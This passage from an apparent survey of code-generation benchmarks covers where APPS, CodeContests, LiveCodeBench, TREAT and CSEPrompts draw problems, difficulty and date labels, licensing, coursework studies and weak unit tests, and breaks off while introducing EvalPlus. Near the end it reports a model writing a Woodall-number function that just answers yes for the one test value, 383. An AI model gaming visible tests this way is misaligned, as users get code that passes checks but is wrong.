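Li and colleagues removed problems whose text was identical apart from spaces and line breaks. This misses a problem that another site has retold with a new story. Hendrycks and colleagues used a looser comparison that measures how similar the words in two statements are, with rare words counting for more. This can mistake different problems for duplicates. Contest setters often publish an easy and a hard version of a problem with nearly the same text, but the hard version has larger input limits and may need a completely different method.

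### Input, output and time limits

Sites also differ in how a program receives its input. LeetCode supplies starter code with a function to fill in, while AtCoder and Codeforces expect a whole program that reads and prints text. Jain and colleagues kept this difference and gave the model LeetCode's starter code. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) standardised the format in *TREAT*, a collection of coding benchmarks that includes problems from practice sites. They wrote driver code that reads text input and prints the result in a fixed layout.

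Small wording mistakes in a prompt can lower models' scores. One TREAT prompt asked for a "script" in a given language. When the language was Java, several models read "Java script" as JavaScript and failed every affected problem, whether or not their method was right.

Output checks also need some tolerance, since the Backspace problem accepts "YES", "yes" or "Yes". The CodeContests checker ignores case and spacing and allows decimal numbers to differ by less than 0.00001. Li and colleagues found no wrong programs that passed because of this tolerance.

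The time limit is also part of the problem, because it rules out slow methods. Chen and colleagues noted that Codex often wrote APPS answers that were correct but too slow to pass. Li and colleagues point out that some harder contest problems can be solved in time only in a fast language such as C++, which Zheng and colleagues ask for. A benchmark that requires Python and keeps the site's limit may therefore include problems that no Python program can solve in time.

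### Attaching a difficulty label and a date

Sites rate difficulty on different scales, which benchmark builders have to merge. For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues classed Kattis problems rated below 3 as introductory, those rated from 3 to 5 as interview level, and the rest as competition level.

The difficulty cut-offs are arbitrary, and two benchmarks with similar names can set them very differently. LiveCodeBench labels Codeforces problems "hard" if they are rated between 1000 and 1300, and excludes anything above that. LiveCodeBench Pro labels problems "easy" up to 2000, "medium" up to 3000 and "hard" beyond that. Backspace, rated 1500, would be excluded from LiveCodeBench as too hard but labeled "easy" in LiveCodeBench Pro.

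Problems from contest sites are easier to date, because a new problem becomes public on the day of the contest. Jain and colleagues store that date with each problem so they can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ends. If a model's developer does not publish that end date, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date. A date from a practice site is less useful, because it may be when the page went up rather than when the exercise first circulated.

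### APPS and its first results

Hendrycks and colleagues name Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces as the main sources for APPS, and also list CodeChef, HackerRank and LeetCode in their legal appendix. The benchmark includes 131,777 tests and 232,421 human solutions, or about 23 solutions per problem. The team split the problems evenly between a training set and a test set.

The problems fall into three tiers. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, are for programmers with one or two years of experience, so they are not all suitable for complete beginners. Interview problems are like those that companies set for job applicants, and may involve trees or graphs. Competition problems are at the level of the most advanced school and university contests. The table gives the share of test problems that three models solved in 2021 with one answer each:

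| Tier | All problems | Test problems | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 3,639 | 1,000 | 1.30% | 3.90% | 0.20% |
| Interview | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0.70% | 0.57% | 0.03% |
| Competition | 1,361 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.68% | 1.12% | 0.06% |

GPT-Neo solved 56 problems, or 1.12% of the test set. GPT-3 solved three, and running it on the whole test set cost about $500. The comparison is unfair because the team trained the two smaller models on the APPS training set but gave GPT-3 only two worked examples in its prompt. About 59% of GPT-3's answers to introductory problems had syntax errors, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's.

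The one interview problem that GPT-3 solved is a game in which two players take turns subtracting from a number. The first player may subtract only even numbers, the second only odd ones, and whoever cannot move loses. If the number is even, the first player subtracts all of it and wins. If it is odd, any move by the first player leaves an odd number, which the second player can subtract whole. So the program only has to check whether the starting number is even. Hendrycks and colleagues say that finding this rule takes real reasoning, but that GPT-3 may have memorised the answer or guessed it.

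Scores rose quickly after that. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 with CodeChain, a 2023 method that has a model revise its own code, reached 71.1% on the introductory tier, 55.0% on the interview tier and 23.3% on the competition tier.

APPS is now also used for training. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains small models on a later version, APPS+. Before this training, a model with 3 billion parameters failed 59.62% of the introductory problems, the lowest tier, even with 16 attempts at each.

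### CodeContests and the value of old submissions

Li and colleagues at DeepMind built CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode, a system that writes contest programs. The training set has 13,328 problems from Codeforces and two older public collections. The 117 validation problems and 165 test problems all come from Codeforces. The team split the problems by date, so the training problems were all public by July 14, 2021, and the validation and test problems all appeared later.

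Researchers tested whether it matters if contest problems are divided into training and validation sets by date or at random. They took one solution from each training problem and submitted it, unchanged, to the validation problems. These copied solutions solved 4.1% of the validation set when the division was random and none when it was by date. A random division of contest problems can therefore reward a model that has only memorised old solutions.

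CodeContests also includes submissions that the site rejected. Test problems come with an average of 196 C++ programs each, 45% of them correct. People who write their own problems rarely have such a collection. Benchmark builders can use the correct programs to check the answers to new tests and to find problems with several valid outputs. The wrong programs show which mistakes people make.

AlphaCode's largest model solved 34.2% of the validation problems. It generated up to a million programs for each problem, and a filter then selected at most ten to submit.

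### LiveCodeBench

Jain and colleagues started LiveCodeBench with contest problems published from May 2023 onwards. Their rules differ by site:

- They took problems from all of LeetCode's weekly and biweekly contests.
- From AtCoder, they used only the contests for beginners, and dropped problems with a rating above 500.
- From Codeforces, they used the two easiest divisions, but these were still harder than the other sites' problems, so they kept only nine.

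The May 2024 version has 511 problems. Gao and colleagues list a later version with 1,055, which is now widely used.

Jain and colleagues set upper limits on difficulty to remove problems that were probably too hard for even the best models of 2024, which has the opposite effect to the filter behind LBPP. This made sense at the time, because a problem that every model fails doesn't show which is better. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the two leaders, solved about 40% of the problems it was scored on. But the same limits leave later models little room to improve their scores.

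The contest problems did show differences between models that did not appear in HumanEval scores. Jain and colleagues compared scores on their easy problems with those on HumanEval+, which is HumanEval with more tests. One small DeepSeek model got 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy contest problems. Many open models with extra training had similar drops, while the commercial models mostly scored about the same on both. Jain and colleagues suspect that the open models' training data was too similar in style to HumanEval.

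Filtering problems by date leaves fewer usable ones for each newer model. Some models had probably trained on earlier contests, so for a fair comparison the team used only the 349 problems published from September 2023 onwards. They estimate that the choice of problems moves scores by 1 to 1.5 points. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points for a 40% score on 349 problems. The team's figure is probably lower because they drew sets of 349 from the same 511 problems, so the sets overlap heavily.

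### Contest benchmarks since 2025

LiveCodeBench Pro has 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school students, and related contests. Zheng and colleagues left out LeetCode, whose problems they consider easier and more likely to be in training data. They save each problem while its contest is running, before anyone has published a solution.

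Benchmarks that collect contest problems rely on the checks that contest organisers already do. A Codeforces problem goes through a coordinator and expert testers, who typically rank in the top 1% of the site's users. The testers write wrong or slow programs and add test inputs until all of these programs fail. During and after a contest, users can submit inputs that break other people's accepted programs, and the site adds the successful ones to its tests. Few hand-written benchmarks get this much scrutiny. But these checks cover only the original page and its judging system, so a scraper can still introduce errors.

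Zheng et al. require each contest to release its full test set when it ends. It isn't clear how Codeforces problems meet this condition, since Li et al. and Jain et al. both found that the site truncates long tests.

The contestants' records make it possible to place a model on the same scale as people. If a problem has difficulty d and a competitor has rating r, the chance of a solution is

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

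A competitor rated 1500 solves a problem rated 1900 about 9% of the time. To account for difficulty, Zheng and colleagues look for the rating that best fits a model's successes and failures, starting from an assumption about what ratings are plausible. In one comparison, o4-mini-high was stronger on one technique than on another, with estimated ratings of 2495 and 1923, although it solved 37% of problems on the first and 75% on the second. The problems on the first were harder, with an average difficulty of 2629 compared with 1777.

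In mid-2025, o4-mini-high solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, with one attempt per problem and no tools. Its overall rating of 2116 put it in the top 1.5% of contestants.

In the newest contests, o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to about 1400. People's ratings seldom drop that far. One explanation Zheng and colleagues offer is that setters now write problems to exploit models' weaknesses, so that contestants cannot use the models to cheat. If that is right, problems collected from recent contests, like those in LBPP, were written with models in mind as well as human solvers.

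*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) uses problems from past IOI contests and ICPC World Finals, which come with medal thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have won five bronze medals and a silver in the IOI contests it attempted. Because the contests were over, the models may have been trained on solutions to some of the problems. *InteractBench* cites several more contest benchmarks from 2025, including OJBench, ICPC-Eval and AetherCode.

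### TREAT and the practice sites

Gao and colleagues collected problems from two practice sites for the code-writing part of TREAT. They took the statement, difficulty label, release date, sample tests and solutions in Python, Java and C++, and kept a problem only if at least one solution ran successfully. The table sets their problems beside the May 2024 version of LiveCodeBench:

| Source | Benchmark | Easy | Medium | Hard |
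|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeeksforGeeks | TREAT | 818 | 603 | 115 |
| HackerRank | TREAT | 142 | 157 | 156 |
| LeetCode | LiveCodeBench | 79 | 113 | 43 |
| AtCoder | LiveCodeBench | 99 | 91 | 77 |
| Codeforces | LiveCodeBench | 4 | 2 | 3 |

From GeeksforGeeks, the apparent source of many MBPP problems, Gao and colleagues got full statements instead of one-sentence summaries.

The two practice sites supplied 1,991 problems, almost four times as many as LiveCodeBench had after a year of contests. The problems are much easier for models than those in LiveCodeBench Pro. GPT-4o solved 66.4% of the TREAT problems that Gao and colleagues sampled, but 9.9% of the easy tier of LiveCodeBench Pro. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 59.5% and 14.1%. The benchmarks use different programming languages (TREAT uses Python and Java), but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

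GPT-5 scored highest of the 26 models on TREAT, with 89.9%. Most models did better on GeeksforGeeks than on HackerRank, which has more than four times the share of hard problems. Five did better on HackerRank, including DeepSeek-R1, which solved 55.6% on GeeksforGeeks and 72.7% on HackerRank. Some models add unrequested examples or ignore the required template, so their code fails the tests even when the method is correct. Part of the variation may therefore have little to do with difficulty.

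The scores for the two sites are better read separately, because the overall score doesn't show how much each site counts. Gao and colleagues say that about half of the sampled problems came from each site, but their overall figures match the per-site scores only if GeeksforGeeks has about three-quarters of the weight.

### Permission to copy

Problem writers, or the sites that publish their problems, usually hold the copyright. Kattis is the exception in APPS, because all the problems from it have a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 3.0), which lets anyone copy and adapt them if they give credit and share the result on the same terms. Hendrycks and colleagues released the whole APPS dataset under that licence.

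For the other sites, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as research. They argue that APPS is non-commercial, includes only a fraction of each site's problems and is unlikely to reduce the value of the originals. They downloaded only public pages and bypassed no access controls. They removed personal details from comments in users' solutions but did not notify those users. Jain and colleagues make the same argument for LiveCodeBench, and add that they use the problems only for academic purposes and do not train models on them.

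Neither team's legal appendix quotes the sites' terms of use. These terms can act as a contract between a site and its visitors, so scraping could breach them even if it is fair use under copyright law. A team that wants to copy problems has to check each site's terms as well as copyright.

The promise not to train on the problems also applies only to LiveCodeBench. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside half of APPS for training, DeepMind trained AlphaCode on CodeContests, and Yin and colleagues were still training models on APPS+ in 2026. Gao and colleagues took only permissively licensed code from GitHub, but they mention no such condition for GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank.

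## Problems collected from programming courses

Programming courses are another large source of problems. Teachers write exercises for people who have never programmed before, along with tests or marking schemes. Some researchers collect individual exercises into a reusable benchmark. Others give a model all the quizzes, projects and exams from a course and mark its answers as they would a student's.

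Raihan and colleagues released CSEPrompts, a benchmark of individual exercises, in 2024. They argued that HumanEval and MBPP mostly contain software development tasks, whereas course exercises check whether a student understands the language. This overstates HumanEval's connection to software development, since one of its problems is to add 1 to every number in a list, although no class had been assigned HumanEval's problems.

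### What is in CSEPrompts

About half of the 219 problems come from practice sites and the rest from massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can take on the web:

| Practice site | Problems | Online course | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edabit | 29 | CS50, Harvard | 29 |
| Python Principles | 26 | CS1301x part II, Georgia Tech | 20 |
| CodingBat | 24 | CS1301x part III, Georgia Tech | 17 |
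| HackerRank | 23 | CS1301x part I, Georgia Tech | 11 |
| LearnPython | 16 | Programming for Everybody, Michigan | 7 |
| Stated total | 118 | Stated total | 101 |

The problem counts for the courses add up to 84, which is 17 short of the total. The missing problems may come from part IV of CS1301x, one of the six courses the team names, for which it lists only multiple-choice questions.

Raihan and colleagues copied the material for CSEPrompts and checked it for duplicates by hand. This avoids the damaged formulas and missing sections that scripts can cause, but it is slow, which may be one reason CSEPrompts has 219 problems while APPS has 10,000. Most of the tests come from the sites and courses. Where a problem had fewer than five, the team generated more with Pynguin, a program that writes Python unit tests.

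The first version of CSEPrompts left out exercises that read or write files or need a command line, because its creators thought language models were bad at these. *On the Performance of Large Language Models on Introductory Programming Assignments* (Raihan, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to CSEPrompts 2.0 and stated more selection rules. A problem had to make sense on its own, state its inputs and outputs clearly, and need nothing beyond Python's standard library. The coding problems stayed the same.

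The team did not follow these rules strictly. Some course problems ask for a program that prompts the user for input, which is a kind of command-line interaction. Two of the sample errors in the 2025 paper come from exercises that use NumPy, a separate numerical library that is the example in the rules of what to exclude.

### One problem from a site and one from a course

The site statements average 28 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the course statements average 158. The longest site statement, at 101 tokens, is shorter than the average course statement.

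One of the site problems, only two sentences long, gives the coefficients of a polynomial and asks for its value at a point x, but the order of the coefficients is missing from the printed statement. With coefficients 1, 2 and 3 and x = 2, the answer is 11 if the list starts with the highest power and 17 if it starts with the lowest. The original web page may well settle this with an example.

One of the course problems is for a program that asks the user for a greeting and prints an amount of money. The amount is $0 if the greeting starts with "hello", $20 if it starts with some other word beginning with h, and $100 otherwise. The program has to ignore spaces at the start and treat capitals and small letters alike. A student might write:

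```python
greeting = input("Greeting: ").strip().lower()
if greeting.startswith("hello"):
    print("$0")
elif greeting.startswith("h"):
    print("$20")
else:
    print("$100")
```

The course statement is more than twice as long as the polynomial one, and nearly every word of it is a requirement.

### Scores on the two halves

Raihan and colleagues ran eight models on HumanEval, MBPP and both halves of CSEPrompts, and reported pass@1. GPT-4o was the strongest. The others were GPT-3.5 and six open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, four of them specialised for code.

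| Problem set | GPT-4o | Rank sum over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| CSEPrompts, practice sites | 93.2% | 30 |
| MBPP | 87.3% | 23 |
| HumanEval | 90.3% | 18 |
| CSEPrompts, courses | 83.2% | 9 |

The last column comes from a Friedman test, which ranks the four sets for each model from 1 (lowest score) to 4 (highest) and adds up the ranks for each set. It then checks whether the sums differ more than they would if the rankings were random, in which case each sum would be about 20. The test statistic is 17.55, well above the 11.3 needed for significance at the 1% level. The course problems have a sum of 9, and the lowest possible sum for eight models is 8, so they were the hardest set for seven models and the second hardest for the eighth.

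The paper labels the first row of these numbers "MOOCs" and the last "Academic". The "MOOCs" label is wrong. It makes the courses look like the easiest set, although the text says that every model did better on site problems. The first score fits the set of 118 problems, since 110 correct answers is 93.2%, and the last fits the set of 101, since 84 correct answers is 83.2%. With the sizes swapped, the nearest possible scores are 93.1% for 101 problems and 83.1% for 118. Two arbitrary percentages would fit both sizes by accident only about one time in eighty. The paper's table of statement lengths also uses "Academic" for the set of 101. The mistake carried over into the conclusions of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, which report that models do better on MOOC problems than on the older benchmarks.

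The same arithmetic supports the stated total of 101 course problems over the 84 listed in the table, because no whole number of correct answers out of 84 gives 83.2%.

The HumanEval score of 90.3% is not possible with one answer per problem, since 148 out of 164 would be 90.2% and 149 would be 90.9%. The team may have averaged several runs or taken the figure from elsewhere. Small differences between the four columns of results therefore don't mean much.

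Raihan and colleagues conclude that CSEPrompts lies between HumanEval and MBPP in difficulty, but this is true only of the average. GPT-4o solved 194 of the 219 problems, or 88.6%, which falls between its scores on the two older benchmarks, 87.3% and 90.3%. One half of CSEPrompts is easier than both older benchmarks and the other half is harder, so a model's overall score depends on how many exercises the team happened to copy from each kind of source.

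### How certain the ten-point gap is

GPT-4o failed 8 site problems and 17 course problems. Miller's formula, from the first section, gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the site score and 3.7 for the course score. The two sets share no problems, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.3² + 3.7²), or about 4.4 points. The 95% interval for the gap is roughly 1.5 to 18.6 points. The site problems are probably easier for GPT-4o, but the real difference could be too small to matter.

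Even this interval is probably too narrow, because a model tends to get exercises from the same source right or wrong together. If each source has about 20 problems and results within a source have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The interval then widens to about −2 to 22 points, which includes zero.

All eight models answered the same 219 problems, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate reliable. If the team happened to pick unusually awkward course exercises, every model would do worse on them. The Friedman test gives good evidence that these 101 course problems are harder for language models than the other 118, but much weaker evidence about course problems in general.

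### Why the course problems might be harder

Raihan and colleagues think the gap exists because academic exercises combine coding with theory and involve more complex algorithms, specialised libraries and stricter formatting.

The problems they print don't support the claim about theory. Their samples from practice sites include the polynomial and the determinant of a square matrix, a topic from linear algebra. Their course samples are the greeting exercise and a program that prints "Yes" if the user types 42, either as a number or in words. Anyone who has learned `if` can write both course programs, while the determinant would be too hard for many first-year students. These few samples suggest, but can't prove, that academic problems aren't necessarily conceptually hard.

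The error analysis doesn't settle it either. It lists the percentage of various Python errors, such as wrong types or misspelled names, for each model and set. The figures for the open model Mistral add up to 92% on the site problems and about 30% on the course problems, but the text says errors were generally more common on academic tasks. It is unclear what these are percentages of. They can't be shares of all problems, because a model that crashed on 92% of site problems could not have the average scores that the paper reports for Mistral.

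Statement length is at least as good an explanation. Longer statements usually have more requirements, and missing one fails the whole problem. A model that gets each requirement right 98% of the time will solve 94% of problems with three requirements but only 83% of problems with nine, even if no single requirement is harder. That difference is close to the observed gap, and it would appear even if the problems tested the same concepts.

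An older experiment shows how much the wording matters. For *Conversing with Copilot* (2023), Denny, Kumar and Giacaman took 166 public Python exercises from CodeCheck, a site where teachers can find practice exercises. In July 2022, they pasted each one into an editor with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then ran on a version of Codex. Copilot solved 79 of them (47.6%) from the original wording.

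For the other 87, the researchers added comments in English but wrote no code. One exercise asked for the average length of all strings in a list that contain a given string s. Copilot had wrongly multiplied the length of s by the number of matches and divided by the length of the whole list. After the researchers added three lines telling it to count the matches, sum their lengths and divide, it got the answer right. The added comments led to 53 more solutions, for a total of 132, or 79.5%. That total doesn't measure Copilot's ability alone, since the researchers had often worked out the method themselves.

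Adding detail to a prompt did not always help. Denny and colleagues suggest that 11 of the 34 exercises Copilot never solved may have failed because the reworded prompt had become too long. Another 15 may have failed because of a particular concept, such as swapping the neighbours of a character, and the rest because the prompts were poor or ambiguous. Models have become much better at following long instructions since 2022, so long prompts should be less of a problem for GPT-4o than they were for Copilot.

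The results by topic are another reason to doubt that concepts explain the gap. On the first attempt, Copilot did worst at choosing between cases with `if`, usually one of the first things a course teaches. It solved 4 of the 22 exercises on that topic, compared with 38 of 65 on lists. Thirteen of those 22 had no function header, so Copilot had to guess what form the answer should take.

Different tests could have a similar effect in CSEPrompts. If a test of the greeting program compares all of its output with "$0", the program above could fail because it also displays "Greeting: ". A function that returns a number, as in the polynomial problem, avoids this. If the course half has many interactive programs, some of its 17 failures may come from the tests. Raihan and colleagues do not explain how their tests handled typed input.

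Unequal leakage is the remaining possible explanation. Both halves were on the public web before GPT-4o existed, but a short exercise on a popular practice site may have more copies, with more solutions, than a particular course assignment. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did best on common topics such as arrays and hash tables, and suggests that one reason may be how often those topics appear in training data. But arrays are also simpler than the mathematical analysis on which the models did worse, so difficulty could also explain the result.

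A rough comparison from 2022 suggests that leakage matters less for this kind of exercise. Denny and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Finnie-Ansley and others, Codex solved roughly half of a private set of first-course exam questions on its first attempt, almost the same as Copilot's 47.6% on the public CodeCheck exercises. If public answers had helped a lot, Copilot should have had an advantage. But the two sets may not have been equally hard, and the models were not identical. *A systematic review of research on large language models for computer programming* (2025) gives Codex a score of around 80% on the same exam questions, presumably after more attempts, which would place it in the top quarter of the class.

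Raihan and colleagues leave the causes of the gap for future work. A cleaner test would shorten the course statements without changing the tasks, or compare site and course problems with the same number of requirements. Until someone runs such a test, the safest reading is that the course half has longer and fussier problems.

### The multiple-choice questions

CSEPrompts also has questions about code that the model answers without writing code. In one, the model must decide whether `(False and True) or (False or True)` is true, is false, or fails to compile. It is true because `(False or True)` is true. There were 50 of these questions in 2024, all from the four Georgia Tech courses. The 2025 version has 100, including 28 from a Python course by Meta.

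GPT-4o answered 76% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 54%. The models specialised for code scored much lower, from 17% for Magicoder down to 6% for StarCoder. The printed samples have three or four options, so random guessing would get at least a quarter of questions like these right on average. StarCoder probably failed to give usable answers, so its 6% is a poor measure of its programming knowledge.

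Raihan and colleagues conclude that models write code more reliably than they answer multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with this, at 88.6% on the coding problems and 76% on the multiple-choice questions. But the two sets of questions come from different courses and may test different topics, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### Giving a model the whole course

Programming courses include more than short exercises with unit tests. For *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (2023), Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues collected all 599 assessments from three Python courses and tested three generations of OpenAI models on them.

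The first two courses used only multiple-choice questions, and passing required at least 70% on each of five tests. GPT-3.5 failed both courses. GPT-4 passed both, answering 85.0% of the test questions correctly in the beginners' course and 89.6% in the intermediate one.

An automatic grader marked the third course's eight programming projects, which were worth 760 points in total. GPT-4 earned 71.7% of the points with its first submissions. The researchers then sent it the grader's comments, as a student would receive them, and let it resubmit until it had full marks or stopped changing its answer. Its score rose to 83.4%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 53.6% to 66.4%.

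These results bear on the file and command-line tasks that CSEPrompts left out. GPT-4 got all 95 points at the first try on three projects, including the one on files and databases. By 2023 the better models therefore had little trouble with at least some file tasks, and excluding them mostly makes testing simpler. Command-line work, however, was an obstacle. GPT-4 did worst on the project covering debugging, testing and packaging, with 14 points at first and 42 after feedback. Some of the project's tasks involved moving files or using a terminal, which the model couldn't do. The limit came from the set-up and no longer holds, because current models work as agents with access to a terminal.

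Teachers' questions have flaws too. Savelka and colleagues examined 67 multiple-choice questions that contained code and that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly. They judged 13 of them, about a fifth, to be ambiguous and GPT-4's interpretation to be valid. Dai and colleagues attributed a similar share of errors on MBPP to faulty problems.

Goodman, Bhunia and Jamieson (2025), in *Benchmarking of LLM Based Generative AI for CSE Undergraduate Curriculum*, gave ChatGPT-4 every exam, lab, quiz and project from two courses at Miami University in Ohio. The course instructor marked the answers, knowing that ChatGPT-4 had written them. It earned 88.56%, a B+, in the first programming course and 93%, an A−, in the later data structures course. Both totals include 5% of free credit for things like class participation.

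ChatGPT-4 did better in the harder course, another sign that difficulty for students is a poor guide to difficulty for models. In the first course, many handouts showed the expected output as a picture inside a PDF. ChatGPT-4 could not read these pictures reliably and made up its own wording, so the instructors deducted points for output that didn't match.

One lab from the first course shows how such marking differs from a unit test. Students write a program for a food pantry that reads a file of orders and reports the profits. The handout names the four functions they must write. Of the 100 points, 20 are for calculating the profit on each order and 10 for the total and the average. Another 30 are for good variable names, style and comments, which typical coding benchmarks don't measure. CSEPrompts would have excluded the lab anyway, because the program reads a file.

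### Recent models on real coursework

By 2026, ordinary chatbots could get nearly full marks on first-year programming tests. In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) gave five chatbots the tests and exam questions from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu, which students take after a Python course. They pasted in the original Estonian text, kept only the first answer and marked it by the usual scheme. They mostly used the free versions because students did, so the chatbots tested were not the strongest models of 2026.

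Each test is worth 16 points and the exam 33. The test figures are averages over three versions of each test:

| | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Microsoft Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 15.75 | 15.75 | 16 | 10.67 | 16 | 14.61 |
| Test 2 | 15 | 15.67 | 16 | 16 | 10.67 | 13.39 |
| Exam | 31.01 | 29.5 | 30.73 | 29.49 | 30.95 | 26.9 |

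The two average scores of 10.67 are low because each includes one program that did not compile and so got zero. Copilot had written three single quotation marks in a row, and Claude had left out an import line. Lepp and Kaimre estimate that, with those slips fixed, the two programs would have earned 15 and 16 points, which would raise both averages above the students'. Of the 30 programs that the chatbots wrote for the two tests, 28 got at least 15 points out of 16.

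That leaves very little room to tell these systems apart. Some of the remaining deductions were for minor faults, such as not specifying a file's encoding or making a method public when it should have been private. Scores had also risen quickly. A year earlier, ChatGPT averaged 23.82 on the same exam questions, in the bottom quarter of the class.

The chatbots earned a smaller share of the available points on the exam than on the programming tests. They struggled with questions about interfaces and abstract classes, which describe what other classes must provide. All five wrongly stated that a Java interface cannot contain constants. They also did badly at matching code to a picture of its output. None reached the top tenth of students. As with the multiple-choice questions in CSEPrompts, writing a working program was easier than answering questions about the language.

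The Estonian questions are less likely than CS50's to have been widely copied, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for the scores. Memorisation is still possible, because the researchers had pasted the same questions into ChatGPT and Copilot the year before.

The models of early 2025 still differed in how well they did on more advanced coursework. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026) used homework from a second-year McGill University course in OCaml, a much less common language than Python. The study gave nine models ten assignments with 53 tasks in total, one whole assignment at a time. To count as "mastery", a solution had to pass every test and follow the instructions, for example by not using a forbidden library function. Teaching assistants checked this by hand.

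The best result was mastery on 74% of the tasks, and GPT-4o reached 69.8%. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons these scores are lower than the usual ones on introductory Python. They marked quality as well as correctness, and they set several tasks at a time in a language with less training data. They warn that the gap doesn't measure how much harder OCaml is, since everything else differs too. Grading by tests alone would probably have produced a higher score, because it would have accepted programs that broke the assignment's rules.

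### Licences, and answers to graded work

Free courses raise the same questions of copyright and site terms as practice sites. Some courses have a Creative Commons licence, as the Kattis problems in APPS do. Such a licence may forbid commercial use, which matters to a company that wants to test a product. It may also forbid changed versions, which would prevent a benchmark maker from even fixing an unclear sentence or adding a function name. If a course reserves all rights, the benchmark maker can ask permission or rely on fair use.

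Neither CSEPrompts paper discusses the licences of the benchmark's courses or sites, whereas APPS and LiveCodeBench both have legal appendices. CSEPrompts takes material from three universities and five practice sites, so the licence terms may differ from one part of it to another.

Using student work raises a separate question of consent. Zhang and colleagues also built a set of 150 faulty programs, written by real students, for models to repair. They used only programs from the 169 of 320 people in the course who gave permission.

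Teachers often reuse course exercises the next year, and marks and degrees depend on them, so publishing the solutions makes cheating easier. This isn't a problem for contest solutions once the contest is over. CSEPrompts links to both the questions and the answers.

The exam questions in the early Codex study stayed private, which protected the exam but kept outsiders from repeating the experiment. Denny and colleagues used practice exercises that were already public and offered their results as a baseline for others. Zhang and colleagues planned to release their benchmark, which used homework that was more than three years old when their paper came out.

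The case for secrecy is weaker than it was. In Lepp and Kaimre's survey of the Tartu course, 87.8% of the students who responded had used an AI assistant for it at least once. Any of the five chatbots could write a nearly perfect answer to the programming tests, so a student who wants to cheat on homework hardly needs a benchmark's solution file. A leaked question still gives an unfair advantage in exams that students sit without AI. Publishing may now harm the benchmark more than the course, since models can learn the published answers.

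A benchmark can also imitate a course without using its graded work. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026) is modelled on the way programming courses assess students. It covers 24 aspects of Python and reports results by topic and level of complexity, much as a teacher might do to find out which parts of a course a student had not understood.

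## Where the tests come from and what they miss

A problem's tests try only a few of the inputs a program could receive, so an incorrect program passes if they leave out the inputs that would expose its bugs. A correct program can also fail if a test is faulty. Researchers have measured both errors and found that neither is rare.

### Who supplies the tests

People who write problems for a benchmark usually write the tests too. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that HumanEval has a median of seven tests per problem and a minimum of one. MBPP's crowdworkers wrote three for each problem.

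Contest sites have far better tests, but collectors often can't get them all. Codeforces, for example, cuts long tests short, and those are the most useful for catching slow programs. The USA Computing Olympiad and AtCoder publish all their tests.

When a course grades work with a program, a benchmark maker may be able to reuse its tests. There may be no tests to reuse if a teacher grades with a marking scheme, as in the Miami University courses.

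Several kinds of tool can add missing tests. Raihan and colleagues used one of them, Pynguin, to bring every CSEPrompts problem up to five tests. Pynguin needs a finished program to work from. It searches for function calls that run parts of the code no earlier call has reached. It records what the program returns as the expected answer, so if a bug makes the program return the wrong result, the test will pass only programs that return the same wrong result.

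A language model can instead read the problem statement and write test inputs directly. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of this method. The inputs may break the problem's rules, and they are always too small to expose slow programs, because a model can't type out a network with a million points.

### A wrong program that passes

One MBPP problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. These are its three tests:

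```python
assert remove_Occ("hello", "l") == "heo"
assert remove_Occ("abcda", "a") == "bcd"
assert remove_Occ("PHP", "P") == "H"
```

In each of them the character occurs exactly twice, so this program passes:

```python
def remove_Occ(text, char):
    return text.replace(char, "")
```

The code deletes every occurrence of the character. Given "hellolloll" and "l", it returns "heoo" instead of "helollol". Austin and colleagues found that all of their best model's answers to this problem had the same fault.

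To see how common this was, they wrote harder tests for 50 of the 500 test problems. The model had solved 33 of the 50 on the normal tests but only 29 on both sets, so 4 of the 33 apparent solutions (about 12%) were wrong. With so few problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 28%. The share of individual answers that were wrong could also be higher, because a problem counted as solved if any of the model's 80 samples passed.

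A model can also exploit MBPP's tests, because they are part of its prompt. One problem asks whether a number is a Woodall number, one of the series 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. Of the three tests, only one uses a Woodall number, 383. The model wrote a program that answers yes to 383 and no to everything else. Austin and colleagues think this kind of cheating was rare. The model solved only three fewer problems when it was shown one test instead of three, so it can't have relied on the tests much.

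### How EvalPlus adds tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to an existing benchmark, and applied it to HumanEval. It works in three steps:

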